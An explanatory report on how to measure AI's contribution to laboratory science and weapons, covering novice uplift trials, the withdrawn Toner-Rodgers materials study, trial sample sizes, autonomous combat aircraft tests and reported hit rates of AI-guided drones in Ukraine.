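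A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a lack of manual skill explains fewer of the failures than the original records had implied. One task required participants to choose materials before starting the bench work. The records showed that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right ones, but only 12 of them succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found that many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat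 of the trial might show a larger benefit.

Other results are more favourable to AI. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that in internal studies by the UK's AI Security Institute, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This is good evidence that novices can succeed with a model, but it does not show how many would have succeeded without one.

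How much AI helps people with tasks on a computer is a poor guide to how much it helps them in the laboratory. In the trial described in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, according to a comparison of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The same comparison lists two earlier laboratory trials, which had only eight and ten participants. With five people in each group, the larger trial's difference in success would have been statistically significant only if at least four more people had succeeded in one group than in the other.

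Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and occupied four people for over a year, according to an article by one of its organisers for METR (2026). AI companies released four new leading models during the trial. The organiser expects trials with experts to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. Results for novices following established methods are weak evidence about experienced chemists, who are more likely to notice bad advice but need less help.

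### Staggered introduction and the Toner-Rodgers paper

A company that plans to give a tool to everyone can still measure its effect by choosing at random which teams get it first. Suppose a team with the tool goes from 4 new materials a year to 6, while a team still waiting for it goes from 5 to 5.5. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, or 1.5 materials a year. This calculation removes the effects of lasting differences between the teams and of events that affect both equally, such as a larger budget for the whole laboratory.

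The design fails if waiting teams learn from those with the tool, or postpone promising projects until they get it themselves. Long delays are an even bigger problem in materials science. If the teams wait six months and a new material takes three years to develop, every team will have the tool before the first result arrives.

The best-known study with this design probably never took place. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described 1,018 scientists in 221 teams at a large, unnamed American company. The company supposedly gave them an AI tool in three randomly assigned waves of 404, 419 and 195, about six months apart, starting in May 2022. Scientists specified the properties they wanted, and the tool proposed materials for them to evaluate and make.

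Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. He also claimed that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, because the best were better at judging which suggestions to test.

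The paper was persuasive because the study design it described addressed the usual objections. Random assignment meant that the company had not just given the tool to its best teams, and two years of earlier data showed how each team had performed before. The claimed gains also appeared in a believable order, with materials and patents after five or six months and prototypes more than a year after the tool arrived. They included physical prototypes as well as computed candidates, evidence that most AI projects lack.

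Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, and David Autor, a leading labour economist, praised the work. Dugan and Lahart report in their Wall Street Journal investigation, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, that a witness cited the work in testimony to Congress in November 2024. The European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service also referred to it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

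In January 2025 the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to Acemoglu and Autor with doubts about the paper. The technology seemed to him too good for its supposed date, and he wondered why a company with such a valuable tool would keep it secret. The two economists took their concerns to MIT, which investigated. According to MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, published on 16 May 2025, the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the preprint to be marked as withdrawn and announced that the student had left.

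MIT has not published its findings, so the public does not have a full account. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. But Corning and 3M, the only American materials companies Elkan knew of with so many scientists, told the Wall Street Journal that they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with him. Corning had also won control of a web address, corningresearch.com, that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered. An early draft of the paper described 421 teams, but a draft five months later described 221.

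Readers could not see the drafts, but they could have noticed other warning signs. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a materials scientist, points out that few companies employ a thousand people to discover materials, and even fewer split them so evenly among metals, polymers, ceramics and biomaterials. It was also odd that a company would run such an elaborate trial and leave a first-year student to publish it. Nearly every result was clear and statistically significant. The paper also rated the quality of very different materials with a single score, which would not capture durability and cost well, though manufacturers often care about both.

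The table that was meant to show that the three waves were similar also contained an impossible number. Specialists in metals and alloys made up 34% of the scientists in each of the first two waves but 20% in the third, yet the table listed the largest difference between waves as 0.04 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a share cannot exceed 0.5, so a difference of 14 percentage points must be at least 0.28 standard deviations. An honest researcher could make this mistake, but a reader who noticed it would have had good reason to ask for the data.

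The claimed increase in prototypes appeared more than a year after the first wave of teams got the tool, when the last teams were also getting it. The estimate therefore depended on an assumption about how long the tool took to affect prototypes, and it would have been weaker than the estimate for materials even with real data.

None of the paper's percentages should count as evidence for or against AI. Whether AI helps an industrial laboratory produce more useful materials is still an open question. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, by Hall, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing account for over half of the average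 scientist's scientific messages. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But they had chosen to enrol in a ChatGPT plan, and the developers in METR's first trial had also been confident that AI would speed up their work.

### Matched projects

Without a randomised trial, researchers can pair each AI project with a similar project that did not use AI. They might match two battery projects by starting date, budget, team size and difficulty of the target. Matching does not control for characteristics the researchers cannot observe. For example, if managers give new tools to their most capable teams, the AI projects would probably have done better even without AI. A leading chip project may also have no close match, and a project from five years earlier would have used older equipment.

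Comparisons between automated and human-run laboratories often have this weakness. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments over six rounds, and Ginkgo's robots carried them out. The project produced a test protein for $422 per gram, about 40% less than the $698 reported by a team led by the scientist Michael Jewett.

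The saving is a real physical result, but the comparison does not isolate GPT-5's contribution. The largest improvement came after the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access and data-analysis tools. They also switched to better biological ingredients at the same time, which might have lowered the cost no matter who chose the experiments. A better comparison would give Ginkgo's own scientists the same robots, ingredients and number of experiments.

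In another comparison, chemists and a robotic system made the same set of 20 compounds. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) reports that the robotic system took 72 hours and the chemists took 120, with comparable quality. The system was 1.7 times as fast, though the gain may come from the robot rather than from AI. The same review includes a projection that automated laboratories will speed up discovery by 10 to 100 times. This is much weaker evidence than a measured time for a whole project, because the projection combines separate gains from robots, better choices of experiment and continuous operation.

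### Removing or replacing the AI

Researchers can also keep the staff, equipment and materials the same and change only who or what makes one decision. Automated laboratories suit this design because their robots carry out every instruction in the same way. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) compares an AI agent with Bayesian optimisation on the same colour-mixing task. Bayesian optimisation is an older method that uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next experiment.

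*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews two measures for such comparisons. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a goal, divided by the number the tested method needs. The enhancement factor measures how much better the tested method's result is than the reference method's. Suppose an AI reaches a target in 10 experiments, an experienced chemist in 15 and random choice in 40. The AI's acceleration factor is 4 compared with random choice and 1.5 compared with the chemist. A laboratory that already employs chemists should use the second figure.

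This design holds nearly everything constant except the step that changes, but it cannot measure effects on the rest of the project. Removing AI from a team that has organised its work around it can also exaggerate AI's benefit, because the team may have lost habits and skills it would otherwise have kept. If the same people repeat a project without AI, they already know what the AI found. Using separate teams would avoid this problem but double the physical work.

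A cheaper method is to replay past decisions. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records available at 20 decision points in real drug-discovery and genomics work, and asked them to choose the next step. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 41% of the criteria on average, which suggests that agents cannot yet replace scientists in choosing what to do next. However, Reilly and colleagues based the criteria on what the laboratory had decided, so an agent could lose marks for choosing a better experiment. They also did not run the experiments that the agents chose.

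### How many projects a study needs

The number of projects a trial needs depends on how much their durations vary and how large an effect it has to detect. Durations usually vary by ratios, so statisticians work with their logarithms. For a trial with two equal groups:

projects per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (log standard deviation)² ÷ (ln of the duration ratio)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when AI has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

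Suppose the log standard deviation is 0.5, so about two thirds of projects take between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical duration. If AI halves the duration, the ratio is 0.5 and its logarithm is −0.69. The formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.48, or 8.2, so each group needs 9 projects. If AI cuts the duration by 20%, the logarithm is −0.22 and each group needs 79 projects.

| Reduction in duration | Projects per group | Projects in total |
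|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 18 |
| 30% | 31 | 62 |
| 20% | 79 | 158 |
| 10% | 354 | 708 |

Spillover increases the number of projects needed. If AI halves project duration but the group without AI learns enough from its colleagues to finish in 20% less time, the measured reduction is only 37.5%, and each group needs 18 projects instead of 9. Greater variation in duration has a larger effect, since doubling the log standard deviation to 1 would quadruple every figure in the table, apart from rounding. Researchers can reduce the number needed by comparing similar projects or by adjusting for each project's expected difficulty, as METR did.

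A chip company could not afford to detect a 20% saving in design time by randomising whole chips, because 158 tape-outs at $20 million each would cost about $3.2 billion. Randomising blocks within chips is more realistic. AlphaChip laid out 25 blocks of the Trillium TPU. One chip with that many blocks would be enough to detect a halving of design time, and about seven would be enough to detect a 20% cut. Engineers would have to avoid sharing the AI's suggestions between blocks. Faster work on most blocks would not bring the tape-out forward if the slowest block still took as long as before.

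For materials, a trial that waited for commercial use would take about ten years on NIST's averages, and by then the tools it tested would be long obsolete. Because 9.8 projects start for each material that is deployed, each group would need to start about 88 projects to end with 9 deployed materials, or about 770 to end with 79. If design took no time, the path to deployment would be about 25% shorter, and detecting that saving would require about 48 completed projects per group. A trial could instead measure the time until a physical sample meets a target set in advance. It should also count failed projects, because a tool could shorten the successful projects while causing more projects to fail.

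Randomising whole weapon programmes is not feasible. Even if the Department of Defense assigned AI at random to half of the 104 most expensive American programmes and waited about 11 years, there would be too few programmes to detect a 20% saving. The differences between ships, aircraft and missiles are also probably larger than those assumed in this example. Smaller units, such as software updates or replacement parts, would give a trial more cases and faster results. For AI inside a weapon, testers can randomise individual flights with the AI switched on or off. This measures how well the weapon performs rather than how quickly engineers developed it.

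## Military technology: AI in design and in weapons under test

Reports about AI and weapons often merge the claim that AI helped people design a weapon with the claim that AI controls part of what the finished weapon does. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters, show why these claims should be kept separate. One of the two CCA designs, Anduril's Fury, came from a small North Carolina company that Anduril bought in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*. The AI that has attracted attention is the software that determines how the jet carries out its orders. If that software performs well, it will be evidence about AI inside weapons, but not about whether AI can design a better jet.

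### New controls for an old aircraft

AI in a weapon can be a practical advance even if every other part is decades old, as with the old drone and its new autopilot. The best-known American tests use a modified F-16, a type that first flew in 1974. The Air Force would gain if AI let it complete more missions, or the same missions without risking a pilot.

Other military AI is only software, such as programs that sort surveillance images or recommend plans. The success of these programs is mainly evidence about AI in software, even when commanders find them very useful, as some find the Pentagon's Maven targeting system. Counts of military AI projects include both kinds. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO review of ten of more than 300 such projects. The ten projects' tasks include identifying targets automatically,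 processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

### AI as the designer

There is less public evidence that AI has designed better weapons. This may be partly because few large programmes have the computer models that design software needs. A digital twin is a model of a product that engineers keep up to date with data from the physical version. In its 2026 assessment of the most expensive American programmes, GAO found that few had digital twins that fully met its recommended practices, and few were testing a complete digital prototype in a simulated operating environment. Without a complete digital prototype, engineers can use optimisation software to improve a bracket or a hull, but they may not learn how the change affects the whole weapon until they build it.

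DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid the company Serco to design *Defiant*, a 55-metre ship that never carries a crew. Serco used search software that could evaluate millions of possible designs, which may count as AI only in the broad sense that the program behind NASA's ST5 antenna does. DARPA bought a single ship as a demonstrator, and it was in the water for testing in 2025. Many of its savings would come from leaving out cabins and walkways, so comparing it with a crewed ship would not show how much the software contributed. A better baseline would be an uncrewed ship that naval architects had designed by ordinary methods.

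In November 2023, General Atomics successfully tested a small drone by releasing it from a larger one in flight. The company made the airframe with Divergent Technologies, which uses optimisation software to shape metal structures and then 3D-prints them. The test was a company demonstration rather than a military purchase. It also could not separate the effect of the software from that of 3D printing, which can produce shapes that ordinary machine tools cannot cut.

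Machine-learning research on explosives and propellants has mostly produced candidate molecules identified by computation. Published models typically predict a property of a molecule from data on known ones, and researchers use the predictions to choose which molecules to study in the laboratory. Armed forces keep much of the later testing secret, so the lack of announced products is only weak evidence that the models have failed.

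Secrecy also makes it hard to check claims that may be exaggerated. In March 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a Chinese ship-design institute had used AI to lay out a warship's electrical system in a day, which would have taken human designers most of a year. The program reportedly made no errors on more than 400 tasks. The electrical layout is only one part of a ship, though people often repeat the story as a claim that AI designed a warship in a day. Outsiders cannot check the accuracy or the speed because they have neither the drawings nor the records of how long the human designers took, so the layout is at best a computed candidate. The estimate for human designers might also include months of revisions and approvals, as Google's figure for laying out chip blocks did.

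### Kinds of military test

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of test. In developmental testing, contractors and government testers look for design faults before production or deployment. In operational testing, normally before full-rate production, the government evaluates whether the weapon is effective (accomplishes its mission) and suitable (reliable enough for ordinary units to operate and maintain) under realistic conditions. Live-fire testing assesses whether the weapon can destroy its target and survive an attack.

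For example, developmental testers might check whether a drone's software recognises a parked truck in fog. In an operational test, soldiers would have to use the drone to find and hit trucks during an exercise, with bad weather, flat batteries and an opposing team trying to hide. A drone could pass the first test and fail the second because its operators took too long to launch it.

AI makes weapons harder to test in two ways. Each result applies to the software version tested, so testers have to repeat the important tests after an update. Operational tests also usually check whether the whole weapon meets its requirements, so they don't have to include flights with the AI switched off, which would show what the AI adds.

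The armed services run their own operational tests, but an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approves the test plans for major programmes and judges whether the testing was adequate. Its reports can show whether a weapon worked for trained troops under stated conditions and what went wrong, but not how an enemy would adapt to it. They are better evidence than a manufacturer's demonstration because the office neither sells nor buys the weapon.

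For their annual assessment, GAO's auditors examine programme documents, send questionnaires to programme offices and interview officials. This is good evidence of delays, rising costs and immature technology, but GAO does not test the weapons itself. For example, Defense News' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the Navy's MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker aircraft for carriers, would reach initial capability two and a half years late and finish initial operational testing 26 months late. Design changes prompted by testing could delay it further. The delay alone does not show whether the aircraft's automatic controls work badly.

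Independent testing has weakened as the Pentagon buys more AI. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian positions from 126 to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number had risen to 45 by September 2025. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 the next year, so the load rose from about two programmes per civilian position to nearly four. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed testing or cancellation.

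Only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on the Pentagon's rapid pathway were on the list in February 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff told auditors the services might use that pathway to avoid legally required tests. Staff also said they had to assess weapons outside their expertise, and Military Times lists electronic warfare among the gaps. That gap matters for AI because jamming is the main reason to want a drone that can keep operating without its radio link. GAO identified a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but reported no confirmed case.

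In GAO's review of the ten AI projects, officials from six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would monitor it after deployment. The risk findings are hard to interpret because the other four projects may be safer or their teams may not have looked as hard, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole group, but the answers about monitoring are a concern because AI that works on a test range can fail when the targets or the weather change.

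### The X-62A against a piloted F-16

The best-known test of AI in a weapon is DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. Its aircraft, the X-62A, is an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and accept different control programs. The AI learned from billions of simulated manoeuvres through reinforcement learning, the method also used to train AlphaChip.

AI-controlled F-16s won all five simulated dogfights against human pilots, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). By the method applied earlier to the Seoul ceramics, this result is compatible with a true win rate as low as 48%. The simulations also lacked rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, which the team added before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. A pilot who can ignore those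 limits can turn more sharply, so the simulated score may overstate what the AI could achieve in a real aircraft.

The first flights, in December 2022, used only simulated opponents and weapons, and a safety pilot was on board. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reports that AI flew the X-62A on 12 test flights that month. DARPA's software was tested in dogfights, and the laboratory's own software in combat at longer range. The programme's manager, quoted by DARPA (2023), said there had been no major problems but that the aircraft had behaved somewhat differently from the simulation.

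In 2023 an AI flew the X-62A against F-16s with human pilots. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first tests of their kind. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and then gradually let the AI attack. Some engagements started head to head, and in others one aircraft began at a disadvantage. The aircraft often came within about 600 metres of each other. Two pilots sat in the X-62A and could take over, but the programme's manager said that in the preparatory flights they never had to. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

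The team could therefore modify the AI quickly without losing control of the aircraft, which matters to anyone who wants to update such software during a war. However, these were developmental tests, and the same organisation built the system, planned much of the testing and announced the results.

The outcome of the dogfights is classified. The test was unusually well designed for measuring what AI adds, because both aircraft were F-16s. Differences in engines and wings would have affected the result less than in a contest between a new drone and an old fighter. The X-62A test might have counted as a fair comparison if the Air Force had released the number of wins from equal starting positions. The public evidence is therefore limited to a working test of safe control.

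Dogfighting is also only part of air combat. Fighters usually try to shoot from much further away, where sensors, missiles and coordination with other aircraft matter more than tight turns, so an AI that always won dogfights could still lose to an opponent who saw it first. The Air Force chose dogfighting partly because its danger and difficulty make it a demanding test of whether pilots can trust the AI.

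### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force's CCA programme aims to put this kind of autonomy into regular service. A human gives the uncrewed jet a task, and onboard software determines how to do it. One piece of software flies the aircraft, and a separate one handles mission decisions, such as which position to fire from.

FlightGlobal's *US Air Force confirms selection of first autonomous fighter coming by year-end* (2026) reports that the Air Force paired General Atomics' YFQ-42A with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick mission software, and Anduril's YFQ-44A with Shield AI's Hivemind. Both pairs first flew in February 2026. At first, the software may only use air-to-air weapons and exchange orders and sensor data with crewed aircraft.

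| Date | Event | Human role or opponent |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | First flights of the YFQ-42A | Developmental test |
| October 2025 | First flight test of the YFQ-44A | Semi-autonomous control |
| February 2026 | First flights with mission software | On the YFQ-42A, an operator sent mission-level commands |
| June 2026 | Production contracts for both aircraft | None |
| October 2026 | An F-22 pilot directs one YFQ-44A | Simulated combat tasks |

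The dates in the table come partly from Losey (2025), *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*, and Taylor, *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*. Taylor relays General Atomics' statement that the YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours while the operator sent it commands. The duration shows that the software could run through a long flight, but such a company statement is weak evidence of how well the aircraft would fight.

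ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* (2026) describes the October test, in which the F-22 pilot gave broad instructions and the YFQ-44A turned them into manoeuvres. This is closer to the intended use than control from the ground, because a fighter pilot has to direct the drone while flying another aircraft. But the test involved one drone and simulated combat. Useful measures would be how many simulated opponents an F-22 pilot defeats with the drone compared with flying alone, and how often the pilot has to correct it.

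The Air Force ordered production only about four months after the mission software first flew. It said it could award the contracts months early because both aircraft had already met demanding mission requirements (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). In September the jets were still due to make their first appearance in a large exercise, Emerald Flag. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the exercise as a new opportunity to test how they work with crewed aircraft. The contracts are good evidence that the Air Force expects the jets to be useful, but it wants speed and has accepted more risk to get it. GAO's 2026 annual assessment has no separate evaluation of the programme, so outsiders still depend mostly on statements from the Air Force and its contractors.

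CCA could eventually provide much better evidence, because the Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft. A common standard lets testers load any compliant program onto any compliant aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. Testers could fly both programs, Hivemind and Sidekick, on both aircraft. If Hivemind did better on each, the software would be the likely reason. Testers could also have a human fly the same jet remotely, with and without jamming, to measure how much the AI contributes beyond the airframe itself.

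None of this would show that CCA is worth its price. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all. The best alternative to CCA might be a smaller number of crewed fighters or a larger number of missiles, so a fair comparison would test each option on the same budget against the same enemy.

### Swarm trials

In a swarm, uncrewed systems coordinate with one another to carry out a mission without a human directing each one. Drones that each have their own pilot, or that fly a preprogrammed route, are not a swarm in this sense.

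Public trials have demonstrated parts of this. In October 2016, three US Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over California, and the drones flew in formation and adapted to one another's movements. In a 2021 DARPA experiment, one person controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones at an urban training site, according to the contractor Raytheon. Both were substantial feats of coordination, but neither showed how a swarm would cope if an enemy jammed its links or shot down a third of its drones.

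In *DOD Replicator Initiative* (January 2026), the Congressional Research Service still expected that deploying swarms would require further advances in AI, communications or both. More recent trials may have gone further in secret. Hicks and Sherman, in *Move Fast and Scale*, quote the American commander in the Indo-Pacific as saying in December 2025 that his forces were practising with Replicator systems "in secure spaces".

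### Replicator and the drone competitions

Replicator was the Pentagon's plan to field several thousand cheap uncrewed systems by August 2025. Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced it in August 2023 and put the cost at about $1 billion over two years. The Pentagon wanted systems that it could afford to lose and that would cost an enemy more to shoot down than they cost to build.

The Replicator initiative appears to have missed its deadline. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) reports a former director's statement that the effort had supplied hundreds of drones by the time he left in the summer of 2025, with thousands more on contract. The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator was on track when they left office in January 2025. They cannot tell whether it met the goal on time,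 but say it may have met it since.

The shortfall is weak evidence about AI, because factories can deliver drones late even when the software works, and thousands of delivered drones may still need a human to steer them. Hicks and Sherman describe long delays in Congress's budgets, which would also have slowed purchases of equipment without AI. Replicator paid for software that lets different drones work together, but the Pentagon has published no results showing how well it performs.

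If the programme bought 3,000 systems for $1 billion, they would cost an average of about $333,000 each, including software and integration. That might be cheap for a long-range system, compared with the missile needed to destroy it, but it would be very expensive for a small quadcopter. The average is of little use for judging the programme's cost target without a breakdown by type, which the Pentagon keeps secret.

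Supporters argue that Replicator's main achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys equipment. That could be true, and it would help AI reach troops sooner. But it would be an advance in procurement rather than in military technology, and it would need its own evidence, such as shorter times from prototype to delivery across several programmes.

The Navy's large uncrewed ships and submarines have also been late. The Maritime Executive's *GAO* reports that auditors traced delays in two programmes partly to the Navy's habit of setting detailed requirements before it had developed the technology. Technologies that every uncrewed vessel needs had no dedicated office and too little funding. In late 2025 the Navy put about 200 projects under one office.

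The Pentagon's newer Drone Dominance Program orders small drones from the manufacturers that do best in competitive trials called Gauntlets. These trials are closer to a fair comparison than a company demonstration, because rivals compete in the same event. A high rank does not show that AI was responsible, since the drones also differ in their motors, cameras, radios and operators.

The first Gauntlet also exposed a production problem. Eleven designs won orders of 1,500 to 3,000 drones each, but by early July 2026 only Neros Technologies had delivered its full order of 2,400, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. After the second Gauntlet, in September, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, Harper reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance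 Program* (2026).

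## Military technology: evidence from war

Combat results are the strongest evidence that a weapon has practical value. An enemy chooses its own methods and changes them when they stop working, whereas rivals in a Gauntlet compete under the organisers' rules. But combat results are also the hardest evidence to interpret. A hit rate recorded in spring may be out of date by summer because the other side has new jammers. Armies publish videos of their hits and keep most of their failures secret. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate because they want orders, and governments at war do because they want to reassure allies and worry the enemy.

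### What the AI does when jamming cuts the link

The most common strike drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. A jammer transmits radio noise that drowns out the link between pilot and drone. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper from a Washington research institute, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres. A pilot may therefore fly most of the way without trouble and lose the link just before impact.

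AI guidance takes over for this last stretch. The pilot finds the target on the video, confirms it and hands over control while the link still works. Software on the drone then follows the target from one camera image to the next and steers towards it, correcting for wind and the target's movement. The camera and computer are both on board, so this step needs no radio link.

The drone still has to reach the handover point. If jamming starts earlier, some systems can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary, partly because a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could make an error and endanger civilians or its own side.

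### Reported hit rates

The most favourable figures come from officials and manufacturers. For the CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She is a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). A Ukrainian official gave the earlier estimates in the table to Reuters, and The Christian Science Monitor relayed them. The result for the TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, comes from RBC-Ukraine, which cites Le Monde. The last row is from *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, an article on a 2026 trial by Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme.

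| Drones | Reported hit rate | Who supplied it | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, most units | 30–50% | Ukrainian official, July 2024 | None stated |
| No AI, new pilots | As low as 10% | Same official | None stated |
| No AI, most cheap FPV missions | 10–15% | Frontline operators, to CSIS | None stated |
| No AI, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Frontline operators, to CSIS | None stated |
| AI guidance | About 80% | Same official, July 2024 | None (a prediction) |
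| AI guidance | 70–80% | CSIS | None stated |
| AI guidance, TFL-1 module | 100% | Test data | 10 launches |
| AI guidance, moving vehicle | At least two hits in three attempts for six of seven manufacturers | Defence ministry and Brave1 | Up to 21 attempts |

The benefit of AI depends heavily on the skill of the pilot it replaces. Raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% is a fivefold increase, but for a skilled pilot who already hits 40% of the time, reaching 75% would be less than a doubling. The 80% figure appeared as a prediction before Ukraine had many such drones, so some later reports of it may repeat the prediction rather than a measurement.

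Ten hits in ten launches are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 69%, by the method applied earlier to the Seoul ceramics. The ministry's trial is better evidence because every manufacturer faced the same task. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The pass mark was lenient, however. A drone with a true hit rate of 60% would have about a 65% chance of passing, and there would be about a 23% chance that at least six of seven such drones passed. The published rules also mention no jamming, no decoys and no human pilots for comparison.

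Reports from the front are less favourable. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) cites a drone commander who described mixed results in field tests, and developers who claimed a hit rate of about 80%. The same article reports that jamming brought down at least half of FPV drones before they reached a target. The commander and the developers may partly be counting different things. Suppose a unit launches 100 AI drones and loses 50 before their pilots can hand over control to the software. If the software hits with 80% of the rest, the developer can truthfully report 80%, but the unit gets 40 hits from 100 launches.

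Comparing AI drones with ordinary radio-controlled ones can also exaggerate the benefit of AI, because fibre-optic drones offer another way around jamming. They trail a thin cable that carries commands and video, so radio noise cannot cut the link. The cable adds weight and limits range, but the pilot can keep steering until impact. By April 2026 Ukraine had delivered 92% as many of these drones as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). Fibre-optic drones may be the best alternative to AI drones where jamming is heavy, but none of the hit rates in the table compares the two.

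The comparison would also exaggerate AI's benefit if the best crews got the AI drones, and understate it if beginners did. According to CSIS, beginners can learn to use automatic guidance in a day or less.

### Scale of use in 2026

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Their use has grown a lot since then. Janes (2026) reports that the manufacturers Skyfall and Auterion began delivering 50,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones with AI guidance in July 2026. According to the newsletter Trench Art, AI targeting came into large-scale use on FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

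*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since the start of the year, but gives no starting figure. UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026) lists about 105,800 verified hits by all drones in January and 255,930 in September, a 2.4-fold increase. The AI-guided share of hits therefore grew about fourfold, which could mean a rise from 1% to about 4%, or from 10% to about 40%. McAuliffe writes in *Lethal algorithms* that reliable numbers are unavailable, but cites reports that AI drones are a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used.

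The totals are more credible than most wartime claims because troops submit a video of each hit and Brave1's specialists check it. But a hit does not always destroy the target (Averre, 2026, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*). Units also earn points for verified hits and spend them on equipment, which gives them a reason to film every success and to prefer targets that are easy to film. Brave1 also has an interest in the results because it helps Ukrainian manufacturers find funding.

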